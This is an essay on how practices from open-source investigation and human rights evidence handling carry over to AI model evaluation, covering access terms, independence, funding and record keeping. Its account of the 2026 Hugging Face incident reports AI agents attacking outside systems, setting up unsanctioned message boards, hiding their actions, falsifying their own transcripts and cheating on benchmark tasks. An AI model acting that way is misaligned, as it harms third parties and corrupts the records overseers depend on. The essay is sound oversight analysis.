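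A shooting at Brown University, where Tripathi had studied, led to both outcomes within a week. A gunman killed two students there on December 13, 2025. Two days later, an account on X posted a Palestinian student's name and photograph next to a police picture of the suspect. Others claimed the two men walked alike and treated the removal of the student's university web pages as proof of a cover-up. Brown said universities often do this to protect someone who is being harassed. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) reports that the student received death threats.

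Meanwhile, a man known as John wrote on Reddit that he recognized the person in the police images and that police should look for a grey Nissan, possibly a rental. Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he did (Fortune, 2025). His information led police to the gunman, Claudio Neves Valente. John had firsthand information because he had encountered Neves Valente several times before the attack, whereas the people accusing the student had only the same pictures as everyone else.

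The rule is harder to apply in AI evaluation. Citizens investigating the Capitol riot could report to the FBI, which was not a suspect, but an evaluator who reports a flaw privately usually has to go to the company that built the model. A private report can keep dangerous details from people who would misuse them, but because the company has an interest in the outcome, someone outside it may also need to know.

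### The common faults and their equivalents in AI evaluation

*Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, lists seven mistakes that three Bellingcat researchers had noticed in recent years. They wrote from experience and did not measure how common each mistake is. The list is about open-source research, so the matches in the last column are inferences.

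| Fault | Example in open-source research | Matching fault in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the original source | Accounts repost war videos from Telegram without a link | Posting one striking output with no prompt, model version or run count |
| Cheerleading | Researchers play down evidence that does not help their cause | Reporting only the tests that make a model look dangerous, or only those that make it look safe |
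| Not archiving | A post disappears before anyone saves it | Keeping the scores and losing the transcripts |
| Lacking context | Baseball fans thought a private flight to Toronto was carrying the player Shohei Ohtani to a new team; the passenger was a Canadian businessman | Calling a behavior alarming without checking whether older models do it just as often |
| Misusing tools | Someone mistook clouds in a satellite image for missile craters | Trusting an automated grader that nobody has compared with human judgment |
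| Editing footage | Accounts add music or watermarks, or trim the clip | Cropping a transcript so that readers cannot see the instructions behind the output |
| Racing to be first | Amateurs named innocent people after attacks in Boston, Texas and Sydney | Publishing on a model's release day before a second person has checked the result |

Leaving out the number of runs misleads readers most when many people are testing the same model. Suppose a model produces a certain disturbing reply once in 10,000 runs. If 1,000 users each try ten prompts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it, and that user is the one who will post a screenshot. Even if the screenshot is genuine, readers do not know how often the reply occurs, just as nobody on Reddit knew how many other men looked like the photograph. An evaluator can fix this with little effort by reporting the exact prompt,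 the settings and the number of attempts, including those that produced nothing unusual.

The original file matters for a similar reason. In the same week as the Tripathi error, AP obtained a spectator's photograph of one of the real bombers leaving the scene. It asked the photographer for the high-resolution version, and its photo staff concluded from the resolution and time stamp that the picture was authentic. An evaluator who receives a screenshot of a model's output should ask for the full transcript.

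Editing can destroy evidence before anyone knows it is important. The Bellingcat researchers mention a video of the shooting of the Colombian journalist Abelardo Liz. Its audio helped investigators work out where the gunfire came from, and that clue would have been lost if someone had put music over the video. Similarly, editing a transcript might remove an early failed tool call that explains why the model later made up a result.

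Tool misuse is probably the fault AI evaluators can most easily underestimate, because they often need software to read thousands of transcripts. Suppose 1% of runs contain deception, and an automated grader catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs, it will flag about 9 or 10 deceptive ones and about 50 honest ones, so about five in six flags will be false even though the grader sounds accurate. Face recognition has the same weakness when someone searches a huge set of photographs for one person, so the researchers advise treating a match as uncertain until other evidence supports it. Bellingcat has itself faced criticism over its use of a tool to analyze MH17 satellite images.

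Speed makes the other faults worse because people skip checking when they hurry. In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, the reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha proposes that journalists treat an open-source finding as "a lead, not a conclusion". Her example is a 2017 Bellingcat investigation that located an execution site and noted what looked like bloodstains in a satellite image. Under her rule, a reporter would look for a witness, or for someone who had examined the stains, before calling them blood. Formal verification steps build on the same idea.

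### Why there is no overall accuracy rate

These cases can't be used to estimate how often open-source investigators are right. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Venkatagiri and colleagues estimated an accuracy rate for the Sedition Hunters, although both studied the group closely.

People remember successes such as MH17 and occasional disasters such as Boston, but they rarely hear about a wrong name sent to the FBI that an agent quickly ruled out. The no-names rule protects the people accused but makes these errors even harder to count. Credit for correct identifications is uncertain too. ABC 17 News pointed out that the indictment of Daniel Rodriguez did not mention Deep State Dogs, and that the FBI might already have identified him.

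Many claims are also never tested. Online investigators told reporters that they had identified hundreds of people who were filmed committing crimes at the Capitol but had not been charged, according to HuffPost's *The FBI's Secret Weapon In The Capitol Attack Manhunt*. In January 2025 President Trump granted clemency to every defendant in the Capitol cases, according to Michigan Public's *Trump gave pardons to hundreds of violent Jan. 6 rioters* (2025), so courts will probably never examine most of those identifications.

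Accuracy is hard to estimate when many claims go untested. Suppose volunteers send in 1,000 names, of which investigators confirm 300, reject 20 and never look into 680. Accuracy among the tested names is 94%, but accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 30%, if all the untested names are wrong, to 98%, if they are all right. It is probably below 94%, because prosecutors tend to start with the strongest cases.

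A fair count would start from a complete list of claims, drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list would include private tips and abandoned leads, and give the date and the investigator's stated confidence for each claim. Someone who had not seen the volunteers' reasoning would then fully investigate a random sample, including claims that the police had ignored. The count should separate kinds of claim, because finding the street where someone filmed a video is a very different task from naming a stranger. It should also trace repeated claims back to their origin. Otherwise a thousand retweets of Quintavalle's name could count as a thousand errors, and retweets of a correct name could inflate the number of successes in the same way.

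Only the FBI could do this properly for the Capitol cases, since it holds the tips. AI evaluators are in a better position. They can log each planned test before running it and ask a second team to repeat a random sample while the model is still available. The sample would need to include tests that found nothing, because a false report that a model is safe is as much an error as a false alarm, and the developer is much less likely to complain about it.

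## Settling access, funding and control before the work starts

An AI evaluator can log every planned test and have a second team repeat a sample of them only if the terms of access allow it. Higgins never had to negotiate access because the YouTube videos he used were public. An evaluator who wants more than the public product has to negotiate, and the agreement largely determines which questions the work can answer and how much of the evidence readers will see.

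### Public access or access inside the company

An evaluator who tests a public product needs nobody's approval to publish the results. Working inside the company gives better evidence, but the developer sets conditions in return. METR labels each of its published model evaluations as done either in partnership with the developer or without company involvement. Of the 15 listed, 12 were partnerships. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers let anyone download the weights.

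In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, so that evaluators could state briefly what a developer had given them. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The labels help readers judge a negative result, because failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence at AL1, where the evaluator has fewer ways to bring it out, than at AL3. But the levels do not cover who may edit the report, which mattered at least as much in 2026.

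Brundage and colleagues argued for confidential audits the same month. Evaluators who insist on publishing everything they see will probably get very little access. The argument is weakest where it compares AI evaluators to financial auditors, who can lose their licenses and be sued if they sign off on false accounts. Most AI evaluators face neither risk, so the public has less reason to take their word.

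The choice depends partly on the question. Anyone can test whether a released chatbot gives dangerous instructions. But a full account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 required OpenAI's records, because Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack and OpenAI had never released the model that carried out most of it.

Evaluators who do both kinds of work have to keep them separate. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer and probably also the evaluator's freedom to publish, because a company will find it harder to object to a report on its public product if the people who wrote it never saw anything secret.

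### The terms of the August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, who was working for METR under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. METR published the terms in unusual detail, so readers can judge them as they would a contract.

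The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. The question was fair, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It was also the question most likely to put some of the blame outside OpenAI.

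The investigation did not cover three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. As a result, the team could explain in some detail what had happened but could say little about how likely it was to happen again.

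OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software store that agents turned into a message board, on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Those limits are sensible for an inquiry into that attack, but they prevented the investigators from examining other activity that OpenAI has disclosed. It said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13.

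The original plan allowed two days on site. The team started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited the investigators back for two more days, and then for another two with a much larger set. The 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity, while the final set of about 1,300 contained a little over 90%. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, one of the report's main findings, which it would have missed if the investigation had ended after two days.

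The team could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out the most informative experiments, such as giving the model the same task with different instructions to see whether it still attacked. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on OpenAI's staff to retrieve the datasets it requested.

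METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 in free credits and raised its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. OpenAI also turned off safety filters that had been blocking the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking. A donor could have paid for the credits but could not have raised the limit or turned off the filters. The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The team relied on it to read transcripts that were too long for three people, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out having been misled by the model.

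OpenAI could redact any non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, it also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the team paraphrased others. The team's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100 quotations. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response. In return, METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and to state at the top of the report whether important information was missing. It stated there that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text pointed out.

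The investigators could consult the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises, a term that looked minor but caused trouble later because they did much of their writing elsewhere. In several places the report says they could not confirm a detail because they had already left. In one case they could not tell whether an agent had gone through with an experiment it seemed to have agreed to.

### Whether the investigation was independent

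Critics replied online that nobody should call this an independent investigation, because OpenAI controlled the scope, the evidence and the redactions, and could decline to invite METR next time if it disliked the result. They thought OpenAI got credit for opening itself to scrutiny while giving up very little control. Some said the team should have withdrawn publicly once it became clear that important activity lay outside the agreed dates. Others objected to using one of the models under suspicion to analyze the evidence. Several critics praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

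Defenders correctly pointed out that OpenAI widened access twice, and that readers knew about the limits because METR had published them. Neither point fully answers the objection. OpenAI widened access by choice, and a company with more to hide could have stopped after two days. Publishing the limits helps readers judge how much to trust the report, but it does not recover evidence that the team never saw.

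The order of events suggests that the team's right to publish the limits of its evidence helped it get more complete data. On August 3 the team asked for a broader set of data, and offered to go ahead without it as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that gathering everything would take too long. On August 7 the team submitted a draft warning that its transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, got a similar answer, and on August 12 invited the team back to see a more complete set. It may have done so anyway, but a developer has an obvious reason to fill a gap if it knows that the published report will describe it.

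Withdrawing would have had a downside too, because OpenAI's account would have been the only one based on inside evidence. METR did not see that account before OpenAI published it, on the same day as METR's report, and checking it was out of scope. A threat to withdraw also works only if the evaluator can tell the public why it withdrew, so it is worth agreeing in advance that it can.

The report's conclusions seem to have been independent, but its scope and supply of evidence do not. Some of the conclusions were embarrassing for OpenAI. A reader can reasonably rely on the report for what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, the period that nearly all the transcripts cover. It gives much less assurance about OpenAI's conduct as a whole, and does not claim otherwise.

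Earlier in the year, METR had tried somewhat different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might cause harm that their developers did not intend. Each company let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. As in August, METR stated whether important information was missing, and it said none was, apart from what the report noted.

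It is better for the evaluator if a company has to ask for redactions than if it has to approve each piece of evidence, especially with a deadline. A company that has to give approval can keep evidence out by not replying, whereas under a redaction rule anything it doesn't object to stays in. The May exercise had a different advantage because four companies took part. No single company could decide whether there would be a report, and one that refused to share what its rivals had shared would have stood out.

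### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It concerned embedded evaluators, outsiders whom a company gives access similar to an employee's. The heads of several large AI companies had just called for such arrangements, and the signatories wanted to settle what would make them credible. They set five conditions:

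1. The evaluator is meaningfully independent. The company does not own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and does not make any reward depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, the power to decide what the report says.
2. The company brings in several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
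3. The evaluator can publish its methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and covers only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding does not depend on avoiding them.
5. Access matches that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

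The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the leaders of organizations that evaluate AI systems, such as Transluce and FAR.AI. The evaluators know the practical problems best, though some would also benefit if companies accepted the conditions. The letter treats embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a substitute for them.

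The letter cites AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. It lists METR's May report, an evaluation by Transluce and a set of principles from SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, as early adopters. With a standard, a small evaluator doesn't have to negotiate every clause with a company that has far more lawyers, and readers can ask which clauses a particular agreement changed. But all three early adopters are evaluators, and the terms protect an evaluator only if the developer also accepts them. The signatories wrote that far more work was needed.

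### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started with METR. It named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

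Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). METR's editorial control is therefore limited. Anthropic cannot change METR's conclusions, but it can remove the evidence for them.

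METR staff began work at Anthropic on August 12, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free tokens. Its staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

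METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they still cannot check whether the remaining evidence supports a figure of two rather than 1.3.

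The open letter would probably allow these redactions, since it lets companies protect critical interests in intellectual property, and those could include almost anything about how a frontier developer trains its models. An evaluator who wants a stronger term could ask for someone outside the company to rule on disputed redactions, or for the right to show the full report to a regulator.

The table compares the two investigations with the letter's conditions.

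| Condition | At OpenAI, August 2026 | At Anthropic, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment, but free credits; OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone | No payment, but free tokens; Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis |
| Several viewpoints | One joint team from METR and Redwood | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture as separate evaluators |
| Transparency | Terms public; OpenAI could redact anything non-public | METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
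| No retaliation | OpenAI can decline to invite the team again | The arrangement is voluntary |
| Employee-level access | Datasets on request; nobody could use the main model | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team |

The last row for OpenAI shows a gap in the letter. The fifth condition is that evaluators get the same access as senior employees, and OpenAI met this for the main model by locking out its own researchers too. After a serious incident, an evaluator may need the company to keep a model available to a few people under tight security.

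### SE Gyges's case against METR as a check on Anthropic

A month before Anthropic's announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to an audit client would probably have to step aside. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would be fairly cheap and would settle more than further argument.

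The other objections are that METR is too small and lacks legal power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work, which may be enough to study one question but not to supervise a company. A bank supervisor can also legally enforce its demands, whereas Anthropic can tell METR to leave. Gyges therefore thinks Amodei's comparison with banking was seriously misleading, and worries that a voluntary arrangement could be used to head off a compulsory one.

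METR's published work offers some evidence that its evaluators are not simply protecting their friends. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to update the public report as the second version anticipated. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators who were only protecting their friends would have had little reason to publish that doubt. But the disagreement was fairly moderate, so it does not show what would happen if METR found something that threatened a product launch.

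The reviews also do not affect Gyges's argument about power, which seems right. METR can inform the public about Anthropic but cannot make the company do anything. METR has previously denied that it was providing meaningful oversight of AI companies, and it wrote of an earlier review of an Anthropic report that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. METR is an embedded evaluator, but comparing it to a bank regulator overstates what the arrangement can do.

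### Who pays

Developers pay for most of the evaluations they report, because they do the work themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts 519 evaluations in developers' own system cards, of which about 166 had some outside involvement. The count mostly leaves out outside tests that developers chose not to mention, so it describes the evidence companies present to the public better than it describes the whole field.

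METR is funded mainly by donations. It lists the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI institute among its supporters, and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Gyges argues that METR's funding is less separate from those companies than it appears. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organization from which METR grew. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a program at the research institute RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

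Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so accepting free tokens is not so different from accepting money. They give a company less influence over METR than cash would, because METR cannot pay salaries with them and would probably survive without them. But an evaluator that plans its research around free access to a company's models would have something to lose if the company withdrew it. The $400,000 in credits at OpenAI covered just six days. It would help if evaluators stated the value of such gifts in every report, as METR did for those credits, and kept enough money in reserve to buy what they need at the normal price.

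For years, Russian officials and some Western critics have pointed to Bellingcat's grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, and from the European Union to argue that it serves Western governments. Bellingcat has answered that it names its funders, does not take money directly from national governments, and does not let donors influence its investigations. Selling workshops also gave it income that no government controlled.

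That answer is only partly convincing on its own, since money that passes from Congress through a foundation is still government money. Bellingcat had a stronger defense, which was that readers did not have to trust it. Someone who suspected its motives could still compare the billboard in Luhansk with the photograph of it, and the courts later reached similar conclusions from evidence Bellingcat never had. An evaluator whose key evidence is confidential lacks this defense, so the same grant should worry readers more. The METR team at Anthropic had to ask readers to trust it on the points where most of the evidence was missing.

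Checking a finding also doesn't reveal how funding affects the choice of subject. A funder who wants investigations of Russia can get accurate ones, while similar conduct elsewhere receives less attention. Similarly, donors who worry about losing control of AI will tend to fund tests for that risk, and perhaps fewer tests of how chatbots treat vulnerable users. The overall picture can be lopsided even if every report is accurate. The best remedy is probably several evaluators whose funders care about different things.

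Pooled funding could reduce a single company's power over an evaluator by spreading the loss if that company withdraws. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year into a fund, and an independent board gives ten evaluators $2 million each. If one developer leaves over a report, the fund loses a fifth of its income and each evaluator loses $400,000. An evaluator funded entirely by that developer would have lost its whole $2 million. The protection disappears if the developer can instead ask the board to drop the evaluator that criticized it.

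A pool of company money has other weaknesses. The developers all have an interest in mild findings, and they can all leave if payment is voluntary. A compulsory levy would stop them from leaving but needs a law. Donor pools, such as the Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden funds that support METR, don't depend on developers, but a small circle of donors may share the same concerns and social ties. Neither kind of pool gives an evaluator access. OpenAI could have refused to share its transcripts with even a perfectly funded team. Pooling solves less than half the problem, but it seems worthwhile, mainly because it lets an evaluator turn down bad terms without going bankrupt.

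### Terms to settle in writing

Some of these points come from terms METR obtained, and others from problems it encountered during its work. An evaluator may not get all of them, but should know before starting which ones the developer has refused.

- The questions, who proposed each one, and which topics the developer asked to exclude.
- The dates under investigation, with a way to extend them if the evidence leads outside them.
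- Which models the evaluator can run, in which versions and with which safety filters turned off. After an incident, this should include keeping the model involved in a usable state.
- How the developer will select records, and what information it will provide so that the evaluator can estimate how much is missing.
- Time on site, the right to come back, and access to the records until the final text is ready.
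- Which staff the evaluator can interview, and whether managers may be present.
- All payments, credits and other help, with an estimate of their value and a promise to publish it. The agreement should also allow the evaluator to analyze the evidence with another company's model.
- What counts as confidential, who on the evaluator's side may see it, and when the restriction ends.
- The permitted grounds for redaction, a deadline for requesting it, and someone outside both organizations to settle disputes. If the deadline passes without a request, the text stands.
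- The evaluator's right to publish these terms, and to say whether redactions removed evidence that its conclusions depend on.
- Control over conclusions, emphasis and tone. The developer can point out errors, but the evaluator decides what to change.
- Whether the evaluator may give the full version to a regulator or to the company's board.
- What happens if either side ends the work early, including the evaluator's right to explain why in public.
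- Protection from lawsuits and account bans for work done in good faith.

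## Recording and preserving evidence so that others can check it

Complete records let an evaluator, and anyone who doubts the result, go back and check a detail. The METR team could not do this once it had left OpenAI's premises. Human rights investigators have specified what such records should contain, largely because courts wanted to know where a video had come from and who had handled it.

### Why investigators wrote the Berkeley Protocol

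In the 2010s, human rights groups and UN missions began to rely on videos from social media but had no common rules for handling them. Mehandru and Koenig's *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* explains that courts meanwhile became stricter about verification and chain of custody (the record of who collected, held and changed a piece of evidence, and when).

OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, responded with the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). The Center had been bringing together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists on the subject since 2009, and the drafting involved more than 150 consultations with experts. People from Bellingcat and the Syrian Archive, which saves footage of the war in Syria, joined the workshops. The 2020 text was an advance version, and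 the final United Nations edition came out in 2022.

The Protocol is non-binding guidance. *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) describes it as a set of minimum standards and finds that investigative bodies still have wide discretion over their own practices. International courts admit most relevant evidence and decide later how much weight to give it. A gap in a video's chain of custody gives judges a reason to trust the video less, but does not automatically exclude it.

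Some journalists think the standard is too high for them. In an article for PITG, Gisela Pérez de Acha argues that a formal preservation system is a reasonable demand on a war crimes investigator but not on a reporter on deadline, and that pretending otherwise leads to "compliance theater". AI evaluators have less reason to object. Few of them expect to appear in court, but their software can record most of the necessary details automatically, and the company they are testing can withdraw the model at any time.

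The Protocol may change. In an undated *Call for Feedback*, UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center and the organization InterJust ask users where it falls short and what guidance they need on using AI in investigations.

### How evidence of the Syrian war disappeared

Hadi al-Khatib founded the Syrian Archive in 2014, after Syrian videographers kept telling him about lost phones and suspended Facebook pages. In *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, Kayyali (2022) recalls that Syrian videos began vanishing from YouTube at a very high rate in 2017, just after the company announced that it was using machine learning to find extremist material. The New Arab reported that by September, al-Khatib had counted about 180 Syria-related channels closed since June. His group worked with YouTube to restore about 20 channels, with some 400,000 videos. Higgins explained in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes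 Syria conflict videos* that a few wrongly flagged videos could get a whole channel deleted.

By June 2020 the Syrian Archive had saved 1,748,358 YouTube videos, of which 361,061, or 21%, were no longer online, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*. The users who posted them had deleted some. The count leaves out videos that disappeared before the archive could copy them, and Edwards (2017) points out in *YouTube Removals Threaten Evidence and the People that Provide it* that nobody can know how many there were.

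When lawyers working on MH17 cases asked Bellingcat for its material, Higgins found that much of it had gone offline, and the group spent a long time looking for other copies.

Sometimes the subject of an investigation removes the evidence. In 2015 the US-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an airstrike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, recognized his own home and his brother's in the video. The coalition took it down in November 2016, after the journalist Azmat Khan asked about the strike, but Human Rights Watch notes that Khan and a colleague had already saved a copy. AI evaluators should likewise finish recording a behavior before they tell the developer, in case a quick fix removes it.

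### The six phases of an investigation

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases, which investigators often repeat as they find new leads. It does not cover AI testing, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Phase | What the investigator does | Equivalent in a model test |
|---|---|---|
| Online inquiry | Searches for material and monitors known accounts, noting the question, assumptions, search terms and search engines | Write down the question, what would count as a positive result, and the planned number of runs |
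| Preliminary assessment | Decides whether an item is relevant, apparently reliable, likely to disappear, and safe and lawful to keep | Decide which behaviors deserve a full test, and check whether the model is close to retirement |
| Collection | Captures the item with its web address and the time | Save the full transcript with the model version, prompts, settings, tools and time |
| Preservation | Keeps an untouched original, works on copies and logs every transfer | Lock the raw outputs, grade copies of them and log every edit |
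| Verification | Checks the source, the file and the content | Check whether the result holds up |
| Investigative analysis | Interprets the material, draws conclusions and looks for gaps | Calculate rates, compare versions and list what the runs cannot settle |

Evaluators need to keep more of their records than citizen investigators do. Under the Protocol, investigators do not have to record every search result and should collect only what they need. Kayyali also opposes saving everything, because a hostile government could use a huge store of footage to identify people and find them. An evaluator, however, has to keep every run of a planned test to report a rate. Privacy and safety are reasons to restrict who sees the transcripts, but not to delete the uneventful ones.

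### Capturing an item and keeping it unchanged

Under the Protocol, an investigator collecting a video that may go to court should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a full-page capture showing the date and time. Ideally, the investigator also downloads the video file, its metadata (such as the upload time and the uploader's ID) and any comments needed to understand it. The investigator should also record their name, their computer's IP address and the time of collection.

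The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible strings, so an altered file will practically never match the original by chance. Two European police officers told Human Rights Watch that they use a system that downloads a page, records the time and computes the hash automatically.

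The investigator then stores the original where nobody will edit it and makes separate copies to work on. A log records who received the file, when, and what they did with it. The Protocol repeats the usual technical advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place, and to recheck the hashes of a random sample because storage decays. White explains that if the case reaches court, the people who handled the file can testify about it, or the court can compare its hash with the one from the day of collection.

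A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the content was true at that moment. If someone staged an attack for the camera, or uploaded an old clip as a new one, the hash will still match. Digital Evidence Toolkit's *Time(stamped), Time(lapsed)* acknowledges that its tool for preserving online evidence covers custody only "from the moment of record".

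This limit matters for AI agents that can edit their own logs, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. A hash computed after such an edit would match the altered log, so it wouldn't reveal the change. It is safer for separate software to write the log during the run, somewhere the agent can't access.

A hash also proves little if the evaluator has the only copy, because the evaluator could change the file and compute a new hash. Publishing the hash on the day of the test, or giving it to a library, solves this. This works even for a confidential transcript, because the hash does not reveal the text, and a regulator who sees the transcript a year later can confirm that it is the same file.

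### What to record about a model run

The exact model version is easy to get wrong because developers often offer the same model under two names. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives the example of "gpt-4o", which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to a fixed one. Evaluators should use the fixed name and also record the date, since *Chasing Shadows* (2025) warns that one name can cover several internal versions. The review *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) found seven experimental studies that gave no details of the model they had used.

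The record also needs the full text of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request), the task, the tools and the settings. Temperature, an important setting, controls how randomly the model chooses words. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends fixing the settings, running each case several times, and using separate sessions so that earlier cases do not influence later ones. Some developers let users fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but this reduces the variation between runs without eliminating it.

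A setting that looks unimportant can change the result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that a Gemini model's reasoning counted toward the limit on output length, so its answers could be cut short unless the reasoning was turned off. An evaluator who had not recorded the limit might mistake a truncated answer for a failure. The researchers saved every model call in one log, so anyone can recalculate their numbers without paying for new runs.

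If a model grades the answers, the record should include its version too. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated older tests of mental health chatbots, using newer models where the originals had been retired. Most scores on one benchmark moved by less than 0.05, but another benchmark gave noticeably different results, probably because the newer models behave differently. If the raw outputs are saved, a later researcher can at least apply a new grader to the same answers.

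### When the developer updates or retires the model

AI models can be retired quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names could no longer be queried by August 17, 2026. The study also shows why raw outputs are worth keeping. A check of seven of its own claims and assumptions found only one strongly supported, and every failure was found without any new data.

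Updates are harder to notice, because a model that has changed still answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) repeated a fixed set of prompts, called canaries, to catch silent changes. Comparisons between runs have to allow for randomness. If a model normally refuses a prompt 90% of the time, an evaluator should expect about 18 refusals in 20 runs. A count of 17 could easily be chance, but 8 suggests that the model, or a filter around it, has changed.

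In that study, one Claude model failed all 12 canary checks because the provider had restricted access to it between the Portuguese and English parts of the work. The researchers kept its complete Portuguese results, reported no English ones and did not substitute another model. After an update, evaluators should similarly keep the old results under the old version's name and dates and do a separate set of runs for the new version, because a combined rate would not describe either one.

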